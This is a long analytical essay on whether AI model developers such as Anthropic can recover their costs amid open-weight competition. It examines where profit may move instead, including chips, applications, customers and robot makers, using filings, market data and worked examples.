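Recent revenue figures allow a rough test of Amodei's suggestion that each model is a separate business. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. If the 85% margin still applied, these models earned about $11.5 billion after serving costs in three months, more than Anthropic's whole research budget of $9.7 billion for the first half of the year. At that rate, Anthropic would recover the $9.7 billion in about two and a half months, or a little over three at a 65% margin, so a four-month lead was long enough in either case.

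The comparison leaves out some of Anthropic's costs. Sales and administration seem to have cost nearly $5 billion in the first half, and some of the research behind the spring's models was paid for out of 2025's smaller budgets. The comparison also includes some costs it shouldn't, because part of the budget for early 2026 paid for models that customers couldn't buy until later. But the result is so far from the ten months in the invented example that these corrections are unlikely to reverse it, so Anthropic's latest models, at least, have probably paid for themselves.

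The 80% figure also supports Dubach's objection that a developer can never stop developing new models. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) likewise finds that new models seem to drive Anthropic's growth. Lorica concludes that each generation of models has to create enough new demand to justify its cost, and that cutting research might raise margins for a while but give competitors an opening.

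### Customers and price cuts

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were, as a group, paying about nine times as much as they had then. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to over 11,900 in twelve months, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

A retention rate of 900% is weak evidence of loyalty. Many of these customers had just started using Claude a year earlier, so their spending grew from very little. If a customer now needs 20 times as much AI as it did then, and has moved half of it to open models, it still pays Anthropic ten times as much. The business lost to open models would show up in the retention rate only after customers' total use stopped growing so fast.

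Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one could reduce revenue substantially. Anthropic also competes with some of its customers. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Anthropic estimates that another 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and it would lose that revenue by enforcing them.

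Nolan reports from the filing that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while other changes, mainly higher use, added about $6 billion. Without the price reductions and discounts, third-quarter revenue would have been only 3.5% higher, so price competition had done little harm by September.

Price cuts have probably reduced Anthropic's revenue more since the third quarter. Anthropic cut the price of rereading for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the third-quarter figures include only one month of that cut. They don't include the 20% cut that came with Fable 5.2 in November. If Anthropic's average price fell by 20%, the company would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue a quarter at the third quarter's level of use, nearly six times the effect it reported.

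### OpenAI

OpenAI's reported losses are much larger. It has filed confidentially for a share listing, so its accounts have reached the public through the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the 2025 figures that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating margin of −160%. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

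In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, more than OpenAI's in all of 2025. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion, half of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI pays to serve those on the free version. It also pays for research. It could therefore have a healthy margin on serving its paying customers and still lose $21 billion in a year, so its losses don't show that it sells tokens too cheaply. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay for what they use. The difference between the two companies shows that selling one of the best closed models isn't enough to recover costs.

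### Developers that release their weights

Developers of open models have lower costs to recover, but also much less revenue. Moonshot reportedly had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper by Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue a month later was $65 billion, over 200 times as much.

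Moonshot's revenue was therefore about $25 million a month. At the 60% serving margin from the earlier example, it would keep $15 million of that, so a model could pay for itself in four months only if it cost $60 million or less. DeepSeek's reported costs suggest this is possible. The company said that training R1's base model cost $5.6 million and that the later reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from its own attempts, cost about $294,000. By comparison, Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $79 million. But DeepSeek's $5.6 million excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts have questioned the company's claims. Kimi K3 is also about four times the size of R1, so it may have cost far more.

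Within days of K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computers to serve them. A shortage of chips limits *R* in the break-even formula during the months when the model is worth most. Once the weights are public, customers who can't get K3 from Moonshot can buy it from an inference provider.

Investors nevertheless thought Moonshot could become very profitable. After K3's release, the company was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual revenue. Two other Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu and MiniMax, had already listed in 2026. The market's treatment of both companies after K3 is some of the clearest evidence that open models threaten each other's developers.

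### How markets reacted to R1 and K3

Taboga compared how share prices moved around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. For each release, Taboga chose a period of a few days in which market commentators had seen a reaction, then calculated how much each price changed from the first day's close to the last day's. The table shows some of the results. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where people bet on the value of companies that have not yet listed.

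| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |

The broad market fell by about the same amount both times, but different stocks fell the most. Taboga argues that Nvidia's shares fell after R1 because, if DeepSeek could train and run such a good model so cheaply, developers might need fewer chips. K3 was not especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 instead added one more good supplier at existing prices, which hurt the companies most like Moonshot.

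Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open model until K3 overtook it within about a month. Alibaba and Tencent also release open models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares hardly moved. For developers that have little to sell except a model, the pattern fits the third link in the argument, but the evidence is much weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Taboga warns that these figures describe what happened and don't estimate what the releases caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chipmakers and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. A standard event study would at least subtract the change each share would normally have shown on such a day. Subtracting the fall in world technology shares is a crude substitute. It leaves Zhipu down 31 points, MiniMax down 13 and OpenAI down less than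 one, with Anthropic up nearly three. The futures also trade thinly, so a few buyers or sellers can move the price.

Even a perfect measurement would show only what investors expected, and they may be as wrong about Zhipu as they were about R1. In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors thought cheap models would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheap models had increased the use of AI, and agents used more tokens for each task.

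### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion by the November amendment, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The largest single commitment Rijo mentions is about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud.

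Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these commitments. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth a total of $630 billion, and found that Anthropic has to pay 70% of that sum whether or not it uses the computers. Its own customers can usually reduce their use or leave at short notice, and at the end of September their contracts guaranteed only $13.8 billion in future revenue. That is a fifth of what Anthropic owes in the next year and 1.5% of what it has promised overall.

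The contracts help Anthropic because computing costs less when a company reserves it for years. Anthropic expects them to replace the expensive short-term rentals behind its third-quarter loss. It is also trying to make its revenue more predictable by offering large customers lower token prices if they commit to a minimum spend for several years.

Anthropic has turned part of its serving cost into a fixed cost. Each token is cheap to produce if customers buy more than expected, but the company pays for idle computers if they buy fewer. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to help it through a bad year or two.

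### Pricing power or a temporary lead

On the optimistic reading, Anthropic's margins show pricing power, the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) made this case in July in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. They argue that Anthropic can invest its margins in new models and so extend its lead over both closed and open competitors, and their central case is a $6 trillion company. Their forecast of a third-quarter profit was right only excluding the donation charge, but much of what has happened since supports their argument. Customers paid well above serving cost while open models were three or four months behind, and the price cuts reported for the third quarter were small. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has used up remarkably little money, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

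On the pessimistic reading, Anthropic has had a brief lead in a market that was growing extremely fast. Each model launched to far more customers than the last, so even a four-month lead was enough to recover its cost, as it was for the developer in the earlier table with sales of $2.5 billion a month. When growth slows, the same lead will recover much less of the cost, and Anthropic will still have to pay for the computing it has ordered. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, considers it possible that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to make those payments. Lorica adds that programmers may be unusual customers, because companies build more software when it becomes cheaper, but an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims.

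An 85% margin doesn't show which of these readings is right, because it measures the size of the premium, not how long it lasts. A developer with a four-month monopoly would also have a high margin. The third-quarter results are inconclusive too. Growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and revenue per dollar of computing fell, as the pessimists would expect. But the filing attributes the drop in revenue per dollar to expensive short-term computing, which Anthropic might not have rented if demand had been weak.

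Anthropic's commitments better indicate how much it needs to grow. It owes about $378 billion from the end of the first twelve months through 2030, or $116 billion a year if the payments are evenly spread. The table starts from third-quarter revenue, $68 billion annualized, and applies three constant growth rates.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Average annual revenue, October 2027 to December 2030 | Revenue per dollar of committed computing |
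|---|---|---|
| 5% | $118 billion | $1.01 |
| 10% | $206 billion | $1.77 |
| 15% | $360 billion | $3.10 |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue per dollar spent on computing and roughly broke even. If its other costs stay the same share of revenue, it needs to grow about 10% a quarter, or 46% a year. It has grown much faster, by 47% in a single quarter, but 46% a year is still a lot for a company of this size, especially when prices are falling. If the average price of a token fell by 20% a year, customers would have to buy 83% more tokens each year to sustain that growth.

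The real requirement could be higher, because a company growing at that rate would probably need more computing than it has ordered so far. Investors also expect more than breaking even. Growth of 10% a quarter would bring revenue to about $300 billion in 2030, but PitchBook calculates that Anthropic needs $345 billion to $450 billion that year to justify the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says a revenue rate of $65 billion is a third of the company's projections for 2028, which implies that Anthropic expects about $195 billion. At 10% a quarter, it would reach only about $140 billion that year.

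Anthropic has recovered the cost of its recent models despite open competitors, which supports the optimists so far and counts against the third link as a general rule. But it could still fail to recover its costs in future, even if token prices don't collapse. If revenue grew by 5% a quarter, Anthropic would spend nearly all its revenue on computing it had already ordered, with almost nothing left for salaries. It could then report a serving margin of 85% while losing tens of billions of dollars a year. It could try to rent out the computers it didn't need, but if demand for AI had slowed everywhere, other companies would be trying to do the same.

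## Where profit goes when models become cheap

If competition pushed model prices down to serving cost, somebody would gain the money that developers no longer earned. The fourth link in the argument is that robot makers would gain it. Most versions of this claim draw on three older theories about business, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

### Why profit moves

In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) asked why companies often earn so little from their inventions. When an invention is easy to copy, much of the profit can go to the owners of the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and repair services.

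The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use it, which EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the staff to do both. They copied the scanner's main features and improved on them. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Its losses drove it into a takeover in 1979.

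In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, Teece explains when profit goes to the owner of a complementary asset instead of the inventor. Competitors must be able to copy the invention, and its basic design must have settled, so that companies compete on price. The complementary asset must also be specialised and hard to build. A running-shoe factory uses mostly general-purpose equipment, so an inventor can hire one anywhere and its owner has little power. But if one company controlled a specialised asset that everybody needed, it could in theory take all the profit.

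Language models meet the first condition fairly well, because developers can distil them and anyone can download the open ones. Robots meet the other conditions less clearly. Companies are still trying humanoids, wheeled machines and fixed arms for similar jobs, and Teece thinks specialised factories matter little before an industry settles on a design. Committing to a design early can also be harmful. De Havilland's Comet jet entered service in 1952, about six years before Boeing's 707, but the company had gone into production with a flawed design and couldn't switch to the design that won.

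In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky starts from the rule that demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper. If flights to Miami cost less, Miami's hotels fill up. Companies therefore try to turn the complements of their own products into commodities, which is the strategy Srinivasan ascribes to China.

Spolsky's own examples show how this can go wrong. IBM built its personal computer from standard parts and published how they fitted together, so dozens of companies began making cheap add-ons. Demand for PCs rose, as IBM had hoped. But Microsoft had kept the right to sell the operating system to other manufacturers, who copied IBM's machine. PCs became a commodity with very thin margins, and Microsoft made a fortune.

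A company therefore gains from cheap complements only if its own product stays hard to replace. Spolsky also thought software could make hardware interchangeable much more easily than hardware could make software interchangeable. A small piece of code can hide the differences between two machines, but people dislike switching from a program they are used to. If the same is true of robots, robot makers are in the position of the PC manufacturers.

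Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor proposed the most general theory in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). Under their "law of conservation of attractive profits" (quoted in Stratechery's *Netflix and the Conservation of Attractive Profits*), when one stage in making a product becomes a commodity and loses its profit, the opportunity to profit "will usually emerge at an adjacent stage".

Christensen explained the reasoning in a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014). While a product falls short of what customers need, they pay for improvements, and a company can improve it most by designing all the parts together. IBM did this in the early years of computing, when it had 70% of the industry's sales and 95% of its profit. Once the product is better than most customers need, they stop paying extra for improvements, and manufacturers start assembling it from standard parts.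 Profit then goes to whoever makes the parts that still limit performance. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, recounts that in PCs these were the processor and the operating system, which IBM had outsourced to Intel and Microsoft.

This theory gives more reason to expect profit in robots, which are still not good enough for most physical work. But it applies only if models are already good enough, and they are not yet good enough for the hardest jobs, where customers still pay a premium, though they are for routine ones. The theory is also poor at predicting where profit will go. In the same talk, Christensen forecast that mobile phones would become standard goods, assembled by a thousand Chinese companies from Motorola's chips and Nokia's software. Three years later Apple launched the iPhone, designing its hardware and software together, and the phone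 became one of the most profitable products ever sold.

### Dividing $100

Suppose a warehouse pays a service company $100 to have a robot unload a truck. A human crew would also cost $100, so the warehouse won't pay more. The service company pays $40 to the developer of the model that plans the work, $30 to the robot maker and $10 for the chips that run the model. It keeps $20 to pay its staff. Apart from the model developer, each supplier, including the service company, just covers its costs, which include an ordinary return on its investment.

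Open models then push the model's share down to $5, which frees $35. The table shows who gets it.

| Situation | Warehouse pays | Model | Robot | Chips | Service company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $100 | $40 | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| One robot maker | $100 | $5 | $65 | $10 | $20 |
| Many robot makers, one service company | $100 | $5 | $30 | $10 | $55 |
| Scarce chips | $100 | $5 | $30 | $45 | $20 |
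| Competition at every stage | $65 | $5 | $30 | $10 | $20 |

A sole robot maker can raise its charge to $65. The service companies will pay because they can still cover their other costs and can't get a robot anywhere else. If there are many robot makers, any that asks for $65 will lose the order to one asking $60, and so on down to $30. A service company with no competitors then keeps the $35 difference, because the warehouse still has no cheaper way to unload its trucks.

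When chips are scarce, robot makers and service companies bid up the price of chips until chip sellers receive the $35 saving. If nothing is scarce, service companies undercut each other until the job costs $65, and the warehouse keeps the saving. The model's price falls by the same amount in every case, but robot makers get the saving only when robots are the scarce item. If robots and chips were both scarce, their owners would have to bargain over the saving.

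Robot makers gain something even with competition at every stage. At $65, a robot is much cheaper than a human crew, so warehouses order more of them. If orders grow faster than factories can build robots, makers can charge more than $30 for a while. Cheap models could therefore set off a boom in robots. But the high prices would attract competitors, and the extra profit would last only as long as they found it hard to build new factories.

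The example is also favorable to robot makers because it uses a job that needs a robot. Almost everything OpenAI and Anthropic earn today comes from work on a screen. If writing software becomes cheaper, robot makers would not gain from the saving, because nobody needs a robot to write software. Their profits would have to come mainly from physical jobs that cheap models made possible, and only a little from what customers now pay model developers.

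### Chips and cloud computing

Chips were the scarce item in 2026. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October and an operating profit of $77.5 billion, a margin of 67%. That profit was more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Nvidia's operating profit had more than doubled in a year, while the average price of a token on OpenRouter fell 13-fold. Nvidia's gross margin rose slightly over the same year, from 73.4% to 74.8%, so customers were not yet forcing its prices down.

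Cloud companies also receive a large part of what customers spend on models. In the third quarter, about $58 of every $100 that customers paid Anthropic went to the companies that supply it with computing. Much of that pays for chips, buildings and electricity, so the cloud companies' profit is smaller than $58. These companies are Nvidia's biggest customers, and the largest of them accounted for $60.1 billion of its quarterly revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing.

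Nvidia's profits may not last, because most of them come from customers building data centres ahead of demand. If model developers can't recover their costs, they will eventually order fewer chips. Nvidia's own supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three years of production costs at the third quarter's rate, so it would be badly exposed if the chip shortage became a surplus. It also expects its gross margin to slip to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, though that is still very high.

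Nvidia is also the clearest current example of a company following Spolsky's advice. In September it agreed to buy the open-model website Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, or about 15 days of its third-quarter operating profit. Huang (2026), who co-founded Nvidia, writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company has published more than 500 models on the site and is its largest contributor. He presents the purchase as a way to broaden access to AI and promises that users won't need Nvidia's chips.

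Nvidia can keep that promise and still profit, because every downloaded model needs hardware to run on. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) describes the deal as a bet that open-source AI will drive growth even as Nvidia's major customers become its competitors. A large cloud company that buys tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips can afford to design its own, but a hospital or bank running an open model can't, so Nvidia has good reason to want many small buyers. Its data-centre revenue from customers other than the largest cloud companies nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion, although that group includes specialist AI clouds that are also quite large.

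### Applications and private data

In the $100 example, a service company could keep the saving if it alone had access to the customer. Stratechery argues that Uber and Airbnb made cars and homes interchangeable and gained by controlling how customers found and booked them. The drivers and hosts who own the cars and homes have much less power. A company that took orders for robot work and hired the cheapest machines could treat robot makers the same way.

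Cursor, the coding company whose Composer model builds on Kimi, began by reselling other developers' models. 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, an account of Cursor's rise on a Chinese financial site, cites an employee who said that Cursor once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Cursor's gross margin was nevertheless negative. Its direct relationship with customers was worth little while another company set the price of its most important input.

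Anthropic then began competing for the same customers. According to 鲍, its executives had privately assured Cursor that Claude Code was mainly a research project. By February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. In January Cursor's chief executive had told an urgent staff meeting that the company must have its own model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, from Kimi's weights and says it did over 85% of the work itself.

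Cheap weights seem to have helped Cursor. TMTPost's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* ("Cursor reached $60 billion but still couldn't escape the model makers") credits Cursor's own models and lower costs with repairing its gross margin. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about 22 times Cursor's reported annualised revenue of $2.7 billion. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that SpaceX completed the purchase in August. Moonshot, which had paid to train Kimi, was reportedly hoping for a valuation of half Cursor's price.

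The comparison partly supports the idea that profit moves from models to applications. A purchase price reflects what a buyer hopes to earn, and Cursor hadn't published accounts showing lasting profits. TMTPost sees the sale as evidence of a limit to what application companies can achieve alone. Cursor also needed computing power, which SpaceX could supply, so the chip shortage affected even a company with millions of users.

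Cursor may not depend on Kimi for much longer. In June, ChinaTechNews' *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026) relayed a report that Cursor was training a model from scratch on the computers of xAI, Musk's AI company. In November, a congressional report disclosed that Cursor was considering phasing out Chinese open models because of the political risk. If it does, it will lose some of the savings that made Composer attractive and take on more of a model developer's fixed costs.

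SpaceX got private data when it bought Cursor. According to 鲍, Musk said that recent versions of Grok, xAI's model, had improved markedly after training on a large amount of data from Cursor. A coding tool can record which suggestions programmers accept and which they rewrite, and a competitor can't get those records by downloading Kimi's weights. Such data fits Teece's description of a specialised asset. However, Musk had an interest in praising a company he was about to buy, and no accounts show how much of Cursor's value comes from its data.

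Private data is valuable only while it is useful and hard to replace. A hospital's records might improve a medical model, but if a hundred hospitals have similar records, a developer can choose the cheapest. The owner also has to control the copies, because a company that has trained on the data may never need to buy it again. So businesses with unusual data will probably earn more by using it in their own products than by selling it.

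### Customers

When nothing is scarce, customers get the saving, but it is harder to find in company accounts because it appears as slightly lower costs at thousands of businesses instead of a large profit at one. According to Anthropic's filing, lower prices and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, which stayed with its customers. Coinbase's AI bill halved through the same effect.

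The fall in token prices on OpenRouter suggests that the total gain is much larger. A customer who needed no more tokens than a year earlier could have cut a $1,000 bill to about $77 by paying the new average price. But some of the work there moved to smaller models, so customers weren't getting 13 times the value for their money.

Customers may not keep these savings either. An insurer that processes claims more cheaply than its rivals earns more profit, but if all insurers cut their costs, they will probably compete by lowering premiums, and the savings will go to the people they insure. This is the most likely outcome wherever models, machines and the finished service all have many suppliers. It would be good for the economy but disappointing for investors who bought shares hoping that some of these companies would keep the profit.

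### The case for robots

The best argument for robots over these rivals starts with the amount of physical work in the economy. The world produces well over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and roughly half of that goes to workers. If a third of their pay, about $17 trillion, is for physical work, robot makers that could earn a profit equal to 2% of it would make about $340 billion a year. Nvidia's third-quarter operating profit, the largest in the AI industry, comes to $310 billion at an annual rate.

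Machines are also much harder to copy than models. A company can download Kimi in hours and run it on rented chips. Copying a robot requires tooling, suppliers, repair staff and workers who know how to build it. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so people can pass it on only by demonstrating it, and Teece names specialised manufacturing as a common bottleneck. Application companies lack this protection. Anthropic could launch Claude Code to compete with Cursor using its own model and programmers, but it would need years to build a robot factory.

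This argument is strongest against applications and weakest against chips, which are even harder to make than robots. It also shows only that competitors enter slowly. Many companies already know how to build machines, and a dozen good factories are enough for a price war. Robot makers can keep their profits only if demand for robots stays ahead of what competing factories can build, perhaps for many years.

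So far, the money is mostly in data centres. Nvidia's edge computing business, which sells chips for robots and many other devices outside data centres, had revenue of $8.2 billion in the third quarter, 7% of the company's total. Its revenue grew 42% in a year, while data-centre revenue grew 110%. These accounts don't yet show a shift towards robots, though one could come later, when robots can do more.

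Forecasters expect the robot market to grow enormously but disagree about how fast. In 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that sales of humanoid robots could reach $38 billion a year by 2035. A year later Morgan Stanley forecast a market of about $5 trillion a year by 2050, including suppliers, repairs and support, with more than a billion humanoids in use. Even allowing for the broader definition, both can be right only if the market grows very fast after 2035. Growing from $38 billion to $5 trillion in 15 years would take growth of 38% a year.

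Both banks earn fees when companies sell shares and when clients trade them, so they benefit if investors get excited about a new industry. The banks also forecast sales rather than profits, and large sales can bring small profits, as they did for PC manufacturers. If companies in a $5 trillion market had an operating margin of 5%, together they would earn $250 billion a year, less than Nvidia alone was earning in late 2026.

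## What robot makers have that model developers lack

A language model loses much of its price premium within months, because competitors can distil it or download one nearly as good. Robot makers will keep their profits only if they own something that takes longer to copy. The usual candidates are movement data, records of failures at customers' sites, manufacturing skill, safety approval and maintenance networks.

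### Movement data

Anyone training a language model can start from the text on the internet. Robot control models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, need data that text and ordinary video leave out, such as how far each joint turned and how hard the fingers pressed. Somebody has to record that data, usually by steering a robot through a task or by doing the task with a hand-held gripper that has a camera on it.

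These movement recordings are scarce, but companies can pay to have them made. Generalist AI, an American start-up, said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of movement data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. If each hour cost $50 to record, the collection cost $13.5 million, about a sixth of what the computing for GPT-4 cost. A competitor could build such a collection without robots by using hand-held grippers to record the movements.

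### The deployment loop

Records of what goes wrong in real workplaces are harder to buy. The hope is that a robot maker's existing customers help it win new ones:

1. The maker puts robots to work at customers' sites.
2. The robots record what they see and do, and the maker picks out the attempts that failed or needed human help.
3. Staff demonstrate the right movement, often by taking over the robot remotely, and the maker retrains its model on the corrections.
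4. The new model fails less often, so more customers buy robots and use them for jobs where mistakes are expensive.
5. The larger fleet meets more unusual situations, and the maker records those too.

Suppose 1,000 warehouse robots each attempt 500 tasks a day and fail at 1% of them. The maker collects 5,000 failures a day, while a competitor with 100 equally good robots collects 500. How much that advantage is worth depends on how quickly failures fall as data grows. A common assumption is

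failure rate = *a* × *D*^(−*b*)

where *D* is the amount of data, *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the speed of improvement. If *b* is 0.3, ten times the data halves the failure rate. The table follows a leader that always has ten times as much data as its competitor, when each failure costs the customer $20.

| Competitor's recorded tasks | Competitor's failures per 10,000 tasks | Leader's failures per 10,000 tasks | Customer's saving with the leader, per task |
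|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 50 | 10 cents |
| 10 million | 50 | 25 | 5 cents |
| 100 million | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 cents |

The leader is always twice as reliable, but customers will pay less and less for the difference. If each failure cost $20,000, as a road accident might, the leader would still save the customer $25 per task in the last row. So the loop should protect profits much better in dangerous work than in picking up parcels. The loop also slows as robots improve, because when they fail ten times less often, the maker needs ten times as many of them to record the same number of failures.

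The maker also has to own the recordings. A warehouse may not want a supplier to keep video of its stock and staff, and a large customer can refuse. If the customer owns the recordings, it can give them to the next supplier, and they become a reason to switch.

Finally, a robot maker needs data that carries over to new tasks and to all its own machines, including future ones, but to few others. Otherwise, it would have to collect new data for each product. But if the data also works on competitors' machines, a software company could collect data from twenty kinds of robot and train a better model than any single robot maker.

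### What robot experiments have found

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how robots' performance grows with training data. They used hand-held grippers to record over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place, then ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Adding demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping.

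If a robot repeats one job a million times in one warehouse, its maker therefore learns little after the first few thousand attempts, except from rare accidents. A maker with robots at 500 different sites learns far more. But the experiment also showed how little work a newcomer needs to do to start. In one afternoon, four people recorded enough data for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks, in new places and with new objects. Few customers would accept a robot that fails one time in ten, so the expensive part is probably improving from 90% to 99.9%, which the experiment did not test.

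Physical Intelligence, an American developer of robot control models, found a similar pattern in housework. It trained versions of its π0.5 model (2025) on recordings from different numbers of homes and had them tidy unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. The version trained on about 100 homes, a number any well-funded competitor can get access to, did roughly as well as one that had also trained in the test homes.

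The most direct test of the loop is Physical Intelligence's work on π\*0.6, from November 2025. Robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. People corrected some of their mistakes, and a second model estimated which actions had brought each job closer to completion. Retraining on this experience more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The loop works, at least for a few rounds. But Physical Intelligence is a software developer, so a company doesn't have to make robots to benefit.

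The largest early study of whether data from one kind of robot helps train another is *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), for which 21 institutions pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The researchers ran 3,600 trials on six robots. For laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded 50% more often on average than the laboratory's own method. For laboratories that already had a lot of data, the pooled data helped only a much larger model.

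The researchers also tested whether one robot could pick up skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. Training on the pooled data raised the success rate in these trials from 27.3% to 75.8%. Without the recordings of the robot that had the skills, the rate fell to 42.8%, so much of the gain came from that robot's data. Most of the robots were arms with simple grippers, and data may transfer less well between an arm and a humanoid with five-fingered hands. But the result is bad news for makers of ordinary arms, because their competitors' robots can learn from their data.

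### Factories, approval and repairs

Manufacturing skill lowers costs and reduces defects. If unit cost falls by 15% each time a maker's total output doubles, a maker that has built ten times as many robots as a competitor has unit costs about 42% lower. The advantage shrinks if both buy their motors, gears and batteries from the same suppliers, because the suppliers get better at making them for everybody. A new design can also make much of a maker's experience useless, which is a risk while makers are still deciding between legs and wheels.

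Safety approval protects a company if newcomers have to collect their own evidence. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars caused no deaths at all, the distance needed for 95% confidence would be

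−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

At 558,000 miles a week, the most Tesla's driverless taxis had managed by mid-October 2026, that would take over nine years.

In practice, governments ask for much less. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Texas and Florida have few restrictions, and that most of Tesla's taxis operate there. California is stricter and does not let Tesla offer paid driverless rides. It allows Amazon's Zoox to offer them, although Zoox has driven far less than Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Companies can also lose approval suddenly. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service about a year later, after spending more than $10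 billion on it. The maker of an industrial arm that works inside a safety fence needs far less evidence than the maker of a driverless car, so approval protects it less.

Maintenance matters because a broken robot earns nothing:

share of time working = time between breakdowns / (time between breakdowns + repair time)

If a robot runs for 200 hours between breakdowns and a local technician repairs it in 4, it works 98% of the time. If the technician has to fly in and the repair takes 72 hours, it works 74% of the time, and the customer needs a third more robots for the same job. A technician costs less per robot when there are many robots nearby, so the largest maker in a city has an advantage there. EMI lost the CAT scanner business partly because it had no network of local technicians. Newcomers can sometimes hire such a network, as Waymo did when it chose the car-rental company Avis Budget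 to look after its cars in Dallas.

### China's two loops

The most detailed case that deployment creates a lasting advantage is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong argues that China gains from two feedback loops that reinforce each other.

The digital loop starts when Chinese developers publish weights. Other developers adapt the models and share the results. The original developers learn from these adaptations and improve their models, which attracts more users. There is good evidence for this loop. Between 8 November and 8 December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face were Chinese, and developers were uploading adapted versions of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate of American ones. By the end of the year, the site had over 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

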